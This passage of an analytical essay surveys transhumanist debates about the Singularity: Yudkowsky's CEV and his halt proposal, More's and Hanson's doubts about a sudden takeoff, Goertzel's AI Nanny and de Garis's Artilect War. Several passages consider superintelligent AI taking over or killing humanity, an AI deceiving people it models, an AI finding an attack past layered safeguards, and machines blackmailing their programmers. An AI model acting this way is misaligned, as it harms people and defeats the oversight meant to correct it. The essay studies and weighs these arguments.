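This is a reason to wish for an objective morality, but not to believe in one. It also isn't clear that people need one in order to change, since Den Otter wanted to become a god without appealing to an objective morality to justify it.

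A better argument for the younger Yudkowsky's position is that human nature might contain a moral flaw that no amount of human reflection would remove. CEV would preserve the flaw, and only a standard from outside humanity could expose it. But a machine searching for such a standard needs some way to recognize it, which brings back the problem of starting content that Yudkowsky had noticed in 2001.

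A sympathetic critic, in *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, thought that the newer plan would fail for another reason. The critic accepted most of it, including the aim of working out what kind of decision-makers humans are and building an AI around an idealized version of their values. But physics as we know it leaves out conscious experience, the critic argued, so people would first have to rebuild the sciences that the plan relies on. (By his own account, Yudkowsky had believed something similar in 1997.)

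Yudkowsky partly answered this in 2004. If human judgement depends on something that no machine can model, he wrote, the AI will find that it can't predict people, and the attempt will fail early and harmlessly. His answer doesn't cover a machine that predicts everything people say and do but is wrong about which things have experiences. Such a machine might replace people with unconscious copies that say the same things, and no failed prediction would reveal the mistake.

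His plan also needs some theory of consciousness, because the AI has to identify which simulations are conscious if it is to extrapolate billions of minds without creating and deleting billions of people. When readers raised this, he called it a worrying possibility and told them, "Ask me again about this problem in a year." The critic's own theory, that the self is a single quantum object in the brain, is much more speculative, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

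### From haste to a halt

In 2013 the Singularity Institute, whose founders had wanted to hasten the Singularity, dropped the word from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that companies grow AIs by training them rather than writing in their goals, so nobody can choose what a superintelligence made this way will want. They expected it to kill everyone and called for an international halt. Choosing between CEV and another goal makes no difference until somebody knows how to install either.

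This reverses most of what he wanted in 2000. He had planned to reach the Singularity by 2010, hoped to keep it out of politics, and advised Singularitarians to evade any rules they couldn't defeat. Now he writes for the general public and wants governments to enforce the rules.

Some of his other beliefs have hardly changed. He still expects a superintelligence to decide the whole future, and still thinks people will be unable to control one that doesn't share their aims. He has never trusted programmers, himself included, to write down the right values. The Institute wants the halt to last until someone works out how to align AI, so he hasn't given up on a good superintelligence either.

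His old arguments against bans still apply. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, seven years after he had begun to retreat, he still thought technology's defenders were "more or less correct" about the harmful effects of regulation. A halt on AI could drive the work into secret programmes, as he had warned about nanotechnology in 2000. He accepts that risk because he thinks the alternative is almost certain death. In 2000, the same reasoning about nanotechnological war had led him to accept the risks of AI.

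## Max More and Robin Hanson: progress without a Singularity to aim at

Yudkowsky expected one event to settle the whole future, both when he was trying to hurry the Singularity and when he was trying to stop it. Max More and Robin Hanson thought this unlikely. They expected superhuman minds and much faster change, but thought these would come from the work of many people. Neither made the Singularity a goal to organize around.

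### The Extropian Principles

As president of the Extropy Institute, More wrote and kept revising *The Extropian Principles*, a statement of what Extropians stood for. The 1998 version defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and listed seven principles for increasing it, three of which bear on the Singularity (More, 1998).

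Perpetual progress means seeking more intelligence, wisdom and life, and removing whatever limits them, "without end". A Singularity could therefore only be a stage in that progress. Yudkowsky's Plan of 2000, by contrast, defined success as the existence of at least one sufficiently powerful mind. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More later called transhumanism a continual process rather than a search for perfection, and said that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable.

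Under self-transformation, people start by changing themselves. More suggested methods ranging from meditation and better study habits to drugs, computers and eventually changes to the brain. People don't have to wait for a superintelligence before starting on any of these. More wanted Extropians to influence others only by example and persuasion, because he thought controlling people was dangerous.

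In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) told the list that he had replaced the principle of "spontaneous order" with that of open society. He argued that no group of experts can understand or control a society made up of "other individuals like themselves", and that changes to complex systems have effects nobody intended. He concluded that people should try many improvements at once, on a small scale and with the consent of those involved, and called this "social parallel processing". They could join strict, hierarchical groups as long as they could leave. More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, kept the argument and contrasted utopia with "extropia", a society whose goals keep receding as people approach them.

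In 2000, Yudkowsky proposed that a small team secretly build a superintelligence to disarm every government. This is close to the opposite of More's open society, but More's principle does not settle whether to allow such a team. An open society would let it work, since its members are volunteers. If the machine can affect everyone, though, the people outside the team have not consented to the experiment and cannot avoid it by leaving. More asked for "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" without saying who should judge whether a project is careful enough.

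More's argument against experts also depends on the phrase "like themselves". A supporter of the Sysop, the ruling AI that Yudkowsky wanted at the time, could answer that a superintelligence would not be like the people it managed and might understand their economy. More needed a reason to think that no single mind would get so far ahead of the rest, and he offered one the same year.

### Doubts about the jump

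More and Hanson both commented on Vinge's idea in a discussion that Hanson organized in 1998. Most people Vinge had talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, but agreed that if someone did, much greater intelligence would soon follow. More had no doubt about human-level AI, but he doubted that much greater intelligence would soon follow it.

He pointed out that the world already contains billions of human-level minds, and that its cognitive scientists have not managed to make a smarter one. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster has no great advantage over a thousand researchers who divide up the work, unless it also has better ideas about what intelligence is. He thought the improvement might take years, decades or even centuries.

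Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, he expected it to change the world gradually. It would need money, and it would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, which would move at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became visible, because they first had to reorganize around computers.

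Hanson argued that improvements tend to get harder, because people usually make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they have been at the job. He thought many people instead imagined an engineer whose task of making itself 1% smarter stays equally hard, so that each success makes the next one quicker and intelligence goes to infinity. Yet although average IQ scores had risen for a century and engineers had far better tools than before, computer chips kept improving at about the same rate. Hanson's explanation was that the design problems had got harder as the engineers got better.

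He also distinguished a one-time jump in output from a faster rate of growth. If an invention halves the cost of all calculations, the economy produces more from then on, but it may go back to growing at its old rate.

Vinge replied that he still expected a very fast transition, but a slow one would be "ever so much safer, and I hope for one". The most dangerous case he could think of was an arms race in which two states each believed the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, and took growing risks in the final hours. He felt strong sympathy for Yudkowsky's contribution, which called the Singularity both good and unavoidable. He also noted that combining these two claims had helped many successful ideologies, whether or not the claims were true.

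Vinge had called the future after the Singularity unknowable, but Hanson wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that this was not meant literally. Vinge now said only that progress would be harder to understand than before. Hanson had wanted a theory definite enough to criticize, and towards the end of the debate he gave up on getting one. As far as he could tell, Vinge's concept was that there would be big changes once there are superhumans, and Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast these would happen.

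### When does self-improvement take off?

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the jump the best objection anyone had raised, and answered it with a theory that described a loop.

An AI's intelligence depends on its computing power and on its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets out of that power. Its computing power is more or less fixed for the first months, but a more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which makes it more efficient and so more intelligent again. If the gains shrink towards nothing, the AI has "bottlenecked". If each gain leads to another at least as large, it has reached what he called the Transcend Point.

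Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 100, in arbitrary units, and its first round of improvements adds 10. How its intelligence grows from there depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before.

| Size of each gain compared with the last | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 90% | 165 | 188 | 199 |
| 100% | 200 | 300 | 600 |
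| 120% | 360 | 1,967 | about 455,000 |
| 120% at first, with this figure shrinking by a twentieth each round | 225 | 243 | 243 |

At 90%, the AI's intelligence never passes 200. At 120%, it soon passes any given level, unless it reaches a physical limit first. The last row gives a numerical example of Hanson's objection. This AI starts above the threshold, but it runs out of easy improvements and stops at less than two and a half times its original intelligence. An early burst of progress therefore doesn't show that an AI will take off.

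Yudkowsky expected the figure to fall unevenly. He thought an AI would get stuck early, while it could only tidy up its existing routines, and then break through once it understood its own architecture and could design new abilities. He expected this breakthrough to come before the AI reached human level. He argued that a program with all human abilities would already be well above human level, because it would also have a computer's speed and precision. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov wondering where to put his queen and examining a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI might also have a sense for code, as people have a visual cortex for shapes.

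Yudkowsky then offered a stronger argument for More's position than More had: all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and this could be because minds of every kind get stuck there. His own answer was that humans don't rewire their own brains. Genes control the wiring through a much simpler process, so our failure to take off is little evidence about what a program that can rewrite itself would do. He still allowed that an AI with just the wrong amount of computing power might stay at the human level for years, though at most ten. He repeated several times that More could be right.

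This is a good reply to More's point about research on minds, where he had compared AIs with human scientists, who cannot edit themselves. It barely addresses his other point, that the world outside the computer is slow. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI would stop improving only after it was clever enough to build nanotechnology, and so would not need to wait for anybody. More had already made an exception for that case, since he expected physical changes to take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence.

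### Growth in steps

Hanson doubted Vinge's argument, but he made a prediction that was just as strange. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians in June 1998 that the economy might go from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every one month to four years, and that this might happen within about fifty years. He later announced a revision of the paper behind this forecast under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000).

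Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of everything the world has produced since two million BC. Economists work out the early figures from population, because for most of history people lived near subsistence and more output meant more people. He found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, fit the 54 data points well. These are the modes in the version he preferred:

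| Mode | Time for the economy to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks odd because this version allows one mode to replace another slowly. It combines the output of an old mode, *x*, and a new one, *y*, as

(*xᵃ* + *yᵃ*)^(1/*a*).

When *a* is 1, the total is the sum of the two modes. The changeover is sudden when *a* is large, because the total is then close to whichever mode is bigger, and very gradual when *a* is near zero. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change to industry, which made farming more productive. By this estimate the world was still halfway between farming and industry when he wrote, which is why the economy was doubling about every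 fifteen years rather than every six.

Each mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as the mode before hunting. Another step of that size would cut the economy's doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, people first notice the change in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

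He also tried adding four exponentials together. This fits the past almost as well as the version he preferred, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. He then tested how well both versions could predict growth from 1900 to 2000 using only data up to 1900. Output grew 37-fold over that century. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold.

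His other forecasts also varied. In the same month as his first announcement, Hanson (1998) used an investment model in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* to put the switch to fast growth about a century and a half away. In another version of the growth paper, he expected a doubling time of "days, not years". He gave a plainer account in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where growth speeds up by a factor of 60 to 250 and the economy doubles every week to every month. But dividing a fifteen-year doubling time by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, respectively. You get the shorter times only if you start from the six-year doubling time in his earlier model.

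A commenter under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had also modelled such figures, thought "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics might be no more informative than verbal argument. Hanson's pattern rests on only two or three earlier transitions, so it is a reason to take another one seriously but does little to predict when it would happen.

### Can a small group cause it?

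If Hanson is right about how modes begin, nobody can do much to bring the next one forward, because its timing depends on what billions of people are doing. His simplest explanation is that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy has reached a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, people in a bigger economy make more attempts, and one of them eventually succeeds.

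Most great inventions don't change the growth rate. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson counted fire, writing, printing and electricity among the hundreds that didn't. His IEEE Spectrum article applied this to nanotechnology, the basis for the deadline in Yudkowsky's Plan. Even a radical version would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy. Wages made up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so only a replacement for human labour could have a large enough effect. Hanson's candidate was the uploaded human brain. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth a few thousand.

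Someone could accept this argument about when the next mode begins and still worry about who gets there first. Hanson took up that worry in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, which they later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). The book begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge when it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

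The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start of many years in the most powerful technology of the century, but instead of taking over anything, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

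Yudkowsky attributed the difference to how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability, and how much one success helps with the next. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better mouse helps an engineer only slightly in designing the next mouse, whereas a better brain helps with everything. Engelbart's case is therefore good evidence about teams of people with good tools, but weaker evidence about a program that improves its own ability to make improvements.

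In 1998, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist and researcher, set out what it would take for a technology to give its first owner lasting power over everyone else. The technology would have to be impossible to stop or hide from. Its owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent any rival technology, able to detect every attempt to build one, and willing to use its power even if desperate opponents struck back irrationally. The United States had the first atomic bomb but couldn't stop other countries from building their own.

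Hanson turned the question into one about social policy. He argued that anyone who fears a single competitor will dominate should want the winner to be only slightly better than the rest. It helps if competitors can learn about one another's work, share technical standards, buy parts from each other or own shares in each other's firms. Antitrust law can stop a few from winning too much, while legal barriers to sharing widen the gap. Yudkowsky agreed that these factors affected how much people needed to worry, and added binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky projects. But he disagreed that dominance itself was the danger, because a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it had no wish to hurt people or order them about.

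The advice is sound if the main risk is that somebody uses an AI to rule, but it can backfire if the main risk is an AI that nobody controls, because leaks and shared standards also help careless groups to build one. If each group that builds a superintelligence has an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the risk of disaster is 5% with one group and about 40% with ten. Hanson would reply that ten groups of similar ability could contain a mistake by one of them, so the mistake need not be fatal. Whether openness is safe therefore depends on how far one machine can get ahead, which is where they disagree.

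### Waiting, banning and experimenting

In a 2002 dialogue with Ray Kurzweil, More distinguished the Singularity as a wall that nobody can see past from the Singularity as an explosion driven by AI. He again preferred a surge, in which people improve themselves along with their machines. He also worried about "passive" Singularitarians, who wait for the event as some Christians wait for the Rapture. He had already written in the Principles that faith in a better future "breeds passivity by promising progress as a gift". Yudkowsky's activists were not at all passive, so this complaint applied more to their audience.

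Two years later, More proposed the Proactionary Principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which in its stronger forms forbids a new technology until its makers can show that it is safe. More argued that people who follow the precautionary principle count the harm a technology might do but ignore the harm of going without it. If a regulator holds back a drug that would have saved a thousand people and killed ten, nobody notices the thousand who die without it. He wanted people to value the freedom to innovate, to judge risks by the available science rather than popular fears, and to count the losses caused by the restriction itself. He also argued that any restriction should be in proportion to how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

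The rule of proportion can support severe restrictions. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could accept More's Proactionary Principle and still demand a worldwide ban, because the harm would be both likely and total. The principle rules out bans based on vague fear, but people must still estimate the risk. It suits technologies whose mistakes people can discover and correct, as with most drugs.

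### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky held an online debate about the future of AI with Natasha Vita-More, a designer and writer who had also been prominent among the Extropians. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate from the point of view of an author who openly favours building AI.

Max More stressed the danger of doing without advanced AI. He said that everyone now alive is dying of old age and that AI could help prevent it. His argument applies the Proactionary Principle to the greatest harm caused by delay, and it resembles one that Bostrom published that year. More's argument doesn't require a sudden Singularity, since a surge in medical research would be enough.

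Yudkowsky still believed that a superintelligence built by today's methods would kill everyone. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Even if this policy set off a conventional war, he would count it as a success if humanity survived.

Vita-More said of the four of them, "We're not aligned", although they were good people who had known one another for decades. The Mindplex article takes this to mean that people can also live with some misalignment in AIs. People who disagree can usually live together because none of them is strong enough to overrule all the others, so the comparison works only for AIs that are limited in the same way.

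Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity because it wants the atoms for something else. Mindplex does not attribute to Sandberg by name any view on whether to build superintelligence. It attributes several proposals only to "other participants", including developing defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases, and combining imperfect safeguards like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up.

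Five independent safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together let through one in 100,000. But an AI that understands all five can look for an attack that gets past them all, so their failures are no longer independent. Whether the AI could find one before people noticed and added a sixth safeguard depends on how far ahead of people it is. More and Yudkowsky had been arguing about that since 1998.

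## Ben Goertzel and Hugo de Garis: the growth of mind as the goal

Max More wanted endless progress and expected people to make most of it by improving themselves. Ben Goertzel and Hugo de Garis, who were both trying to build thinking machines, cared at least as much about the minds that might come after people as about people themselves. They thought they already knew roughly what was good, which was more and greater mind in the universe. Neither argued, as Yudkowsky had in his Externalist years, that we need a superintelligence because nobody knows what is right.

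### Happiness, growth and choice

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) used "Transcension" for any fundamental change that technology brings about in the nature of life and mind. A Singularity is a fast Transcension, but a change that took ten thousand years would also count as a Transcension. He saw three possibilities for how much our present choices matter. The outcome may depend on how people bring the Transcension about, it may be the same however they do it, or humans may join other minds that made the change long ago. He had no idea how likely each was. Aiming for a particular kind of Transcension makes sense only in the first case.

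Goertzel started with "Cosmic Hedonism", which says to maximize the total happiness in the universe. But that might produce one endless "universal orgasm" in which nobody thinks about anything, so he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. An AI that followed the resulting principle, Joyous Growth, might painlessly replace humans with better minds, since humans are far from maximally happy and, in his words, "basically begging to be transcended". He therefore added choice as a third value and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth: "Maximize happiness, growth and choice".

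Choice is something to weigh against the other two, and doesn't give anyone a veto. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. He set no weights, and human survival could depend on them. Suppose an AI scores two plans out of ten on each value:

| Plan | Happiness | Growth | Choice | Total | Total if choice counts double |
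|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the Earth to humans | 6 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Turn the Earth into better minds | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Goertzel considered putting choice first and using happiness and growth only to settle conflicts. He decided against it because everyone might then choose to play video games alone forever, unhappy and learning nothing. That is a drawback for someone who values growth as much as he did, but a person who mainly wants to be left alone would prefer the version he rejected.

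Goertzel didn't think that reason could prove any of this, and he admitted that his principle suited a modern American. But he also thought that joy, growth and choice were "universal attractors", patterns that many complex systems tend to fall into. As evidence, he pointed out that the universe grows and that evolution has produced creatures with stronger wills and, in his view, more joy. This may explain why such values would spread, but it isn't a reason to hold them, just as the fact that parasites turn up wherever life evolves isn't a reason to encourage them.

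### Which values survive a rewrite?

Goertzel wanted attractors because an AI that improves itself will rewrite its own code many times, and its builders need its goals to last. He suspected that "Don't kill humans" would last no better than "Don't eat yellow snow", because both are specific rules. He thought that "humaneness", the mixture of human ideals on which Yudkowsky wanted to base Friendly AI, was also too messy to last. He expected more abstract principles to be more likely to survive, but he called this an intuition and hoped to test it on simple self-modifying AIs.

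Even a very durable principle will eventually be lost if nothing corrects the errors introduced when an AI rewrites itself. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing a specific rule and a 0.01% chance of losing an abstract principle. After 1,000 rewrites, the rule is almost certainly gone, while the principle has a 90% chance of surviving. After 100,000, the principle is almost certainly gone too. For a goal to last, the AI has to check each new version of itself against that goal, and an AI that does this reliably might preserve a specific goal just as well as an abstract one.

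Abstract principles also leave more room for reinterpretation. Goertzel expected joy, growth and choice to start with human meanings and acquire others as the AI changed. For example, an AI might come to believe that you have "chosen" something because a wiser version of you would have agreed to it. Abstraction would also help bad goals survive. Goertzel thought a lust for power would be simple and abstract enough to persist, although he doubted that an AI would have one unless somebody programmed it in.

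Goertzel's separate complaint about humaneness was that an AI built on human ideals might believe in God, because most people do and consider this a good thing about themselves. He thought the belief did more harm than good, and felt responsible for keeping it out of any AI. He conceded that overruling most of humanity might look "bizarrely egomaniacal", but pointed out that most people once accepted slavery. Later that year, Yudkowsky proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Goertzel had already objected that nobody can define "wiser humans" without some further ethical standard. His own principle needs one too, because somebody has to decide what counts as happiness and growth.

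### AI Buddha or AI Big Brother

Goertzel feared that technology would soon make it easy for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life on Earth. He was highly sceptical that people would give up advanced technology or that education would make them peaceful, and only a little more hopeful about technical safeguards. He thought it more promising to alter the human brain, or to build one of two kinds of AI.

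An "AI Buddha" would follow a principle such as Voluntary Joyous Growth and improve itself without limit. An "AI Big Brother", which Goertzel also called a Singularity Steward, would be somewhat smarter than people and would try to keep itself and them much as they were. It would watch everyone and stop them from developing dangerous technology, perhaps by scanning their brains for thoughts about self-modifying AI. Goertzel disliked the idea but took it seriously. He imagined people living in small city-states of their choice while the Steward and selected scientists slowly studied the Transcension. They would go ahead with it only if the vast majority of humans agreed.

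Goertzel didn't want one person or a tiny research team to choose the principles. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee that people who wanted to go on living as they do now would be able to. The builders could lie about this, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or launch the AI against their will. He chose persuasion, as someone who values choice should. He was optimistic because people eventually accept nearly every technology.

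He advised studying AI below the human level quickly and carefully, then presenting the results to the public. If self-modifying AI looked too dangerous, people should build a Steward and proceed slowly. If the danger looked acceptable compared with the other dangers they faced, they should build self-modifying AIs as fast as possible and teach them ethics. In either case, the last step was to "Hope for the best!"

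Goertzel wanted an AI's ethics to be built into its design as well as taught. In his design, Novamente, the processes that invent concepts would earn rewards for concepts that contained new patterns and tended to make the system feel good. But this rewards the AI for its own happiness, which is different from caring about anyone else's. Goertzel also proposed giving an AI special units for simulating other minds, to orient it towards respecting them. These would help it understand people, but it could also use that understanding to deceive them.

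### The Scary Idea

Goertzel for a time held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. In 2008, the Institute and his company provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When he blogged about his work in 2010, readers influenced by the Institute told him they hoped it would fail. One said that anybody who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

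He replied that October in an essay on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four claims that he attributed to the Institute's circle:

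1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this plausible, but thought that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed throughout history and would go on changing.
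3. A hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself too fast for anyone to stop it, is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level. He thought it possible, but only after an AI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist. He said nobody could estimate this yet, because it would depend on features of the AI that researchers had still to discover.

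Some readers answered that Goertzel had misunderstood the second claim. They thought the main difficulty was putting roughly human values into a machine in the first place, and that most AI programmers underestimated it. Goertzel's historical evidence doesn't answer this objection, because everyone whose values changed had a human brain, which a machine lacks.

Goertzel was right that showing something to be possible doesn't show it to be likely, but his doubts don't make the danger small. If there is a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 40% chance that an AI which seemed friendly beforehand turns out not to be after one, the chance of disaster is 20%. That's too low to support the Scary Idea as he worded it, but many people would still want to wait.

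Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof would rely on current physics, which may change, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody has. He suspected that any powerful AI running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched one design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

If he is right, one could conclude either that people should build the machine without a proof or that they shouldn't build it. He drew the first conclusion because he believed that nobody could halt technology and that AGI would cure diseases. He reversed the Holocaust remark by saying that anyone who avoids building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma".

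He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, study how they behave, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on. This is a reasonable way to find many faults, and a theory developed with nothing to test it on can also go wrong. But the plan relies on early AIs not taking off during the experiments, and on their behaviour being a good guide to that of much stronger AIs. Good behaviour from an AI too weak to get away with anything else is little evidence that a stronger one would behave well.

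The two sides kept talking, and in January 2012 the Institute's director began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) with their points of agreement, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. A month later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that a guarantee of friendliness was unlikely, but that people could take a path between holding AGI back and "plunging recklessly" ahead.

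### A nanny for two hundred years

Goertzel had meanwhile returned to the Steward. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI that would delay a full Singularity, allowing only what More had called a Surge, while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. The AI would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which he considered a modest lead. It would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance.

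Its programmed goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and blocking any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against raising its own intelligence quickly, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

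Goertzel's argument for an AI Nanny had five premises. Nobody can halt technological progress, it takes less and less skill to do great damage, and people are becoming less able to monitor these dangers themselves. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably brings about a good Singularity. A permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable, so the Nanny should be temporary.

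The weakest claim is that a Nanny would be easier to build. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a *safe* Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel has a partial answer, because the Nanny doesn't have to keep its goals through thousands of radical rewrites of itself. But somebody still has to tell it what counts as an involuntary death or a threatening technology, and a year earlier Goertzel had called human values too "nebulous and fuzzy" to state precisely. He wanted the Nanny to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its goals, but admitted that it might misread that instruction too.

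The handover is also odd because the Nanny must give way to a more intelligent AI by a certain date, whether or not anyone has learned to make such an AI safe. Goertzel suggested launching the Nanny again if the problem was still unsolved, which would help only if people still had the power to do so. He wrote "Oops" about the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw just after the first launch.

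Goertzel insisted that he found the idea of an AI Nanny irritating and wanted the Singularity "yesterday", but had heard no realistic alternative that was less odious. In a journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) presented the Nanny as an example of what Chalmers called a motivational defeater, a way for people to choose to stop the intelligence explosion. This version also allowed for a Nanny that prevented the Singularity forever.

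### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists

Goertzel's friend Hugo de Garis, an Australian who built artificial neural circuits in Japan, Belgium and the United States, expected no such pause. He had been writing about the politics of superhuman machines since *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). Hal Finney told his fellow subscribers to the Extropians list about de Garis's ideas in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997). De Garis developed them in *The Artilect War*, which he circulated in a 2001 version and published as a book in 2005.

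An "artilect", or artificial intellect, is a machine of godlike intelligence. In a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimated that the brain handles about 10¹⁶ bits per second, since it has about 10¹⁵ connections, each signalling up to ten times a second. A handheld object that stored one bit on each atom and switched each atom in a quadrillionth of a second would handle about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many. He expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, but no such device existed by then. He knew that speed isn't the same as intelligence, and expected brain science to provide what else was needed.

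De Garis predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build artilects. Cosmists would want to build them even at the risk of human extinction. Terrans would want to forbid them, and would kill Cosmists if necessary. A third group, the Cyborgs or Cyborgists, would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

De Garis thought that the third group would not settle the dispute. He calculated that a grain of matter the size of a sugar crystal could do trillions of times more computing than a human brain. If a mother put one into her baby's brain, only about a trillionth of its thinking would still be human, and he said that she would in effect have killed the baby. But people could add much less than a grain, over many years. His better objection was that people would upgrade at different rates, so those who stayed human would fear the others.

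### Why a Cosmist would take the risk

De Garis thought his strongest argument was the "big picture". Humans live for eighty years on a tiny planet in a universe with billions of galaxies, so he thought their survival hardly mattered. Artilects could live forever, explore that universe and understand it. He also felt that building them would satisfy a religious longing without requiring him to believe anything unscientific, and that striving for more is part of human nature.

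But if humans are unimportant because the universe is vast and indifferent, then an artilect the size of an asteroid is unimportant too. De Garis needed another reason to think that great intelligence is valuable, and he tried to provide one with a story. An alien visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. There will be no plants, no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. He argued that if this is a tragedy, then refusing to build artilects is also a tragedy.

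The story is persuasive about what would be lost, but much less so about what should be sacrificed to prevent that loss. The bacteria had no wishes or plans, and larger creatures didn't exterminate them, so they are still here in enormous numbers. De Garis also said we are too stupid to know what an artilect's equivalent of the Ninth would be, in which case we can't know that it would be worth dying for.

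De Garis wrote that the more fanatical Cosmists would value one artilect at a trillion trillion human lives. At that value, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a single artilect would be worth a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people on Earth, so the Cosmist can hardly lose the argument. But de Garis offers only awe in support of the figure, and anyone who doubts it has no reason to accept the gamble.

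De Garis was himself torn, calling himself a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. He had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants, and he wrote the book so that people could stop the Cosmists if they wished. He went on building artificial brains because he thought dangerous machines were decades away and useful ones much nearer.

### Would there be a war?

In the 2001 version, artificial brains get cleverer every year until something goes badly wrong. De Garis found it hard to predict what, but suggested that soldier robots might get out of control or that a network of machines might blackmail its programmers. Public pressure eventually leads nearly every country to adopt a ban. The Cosmists go underground and move to an asteroid, disguised as a mining company, where they build artilects and advanced weapons. The Terrans find out, and the two sides fight. In the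 2008 paper, the Terrans strike first, seizing a world government and killing millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs before artilects can protect them. The Cosmists, who expected the attack, strike back.

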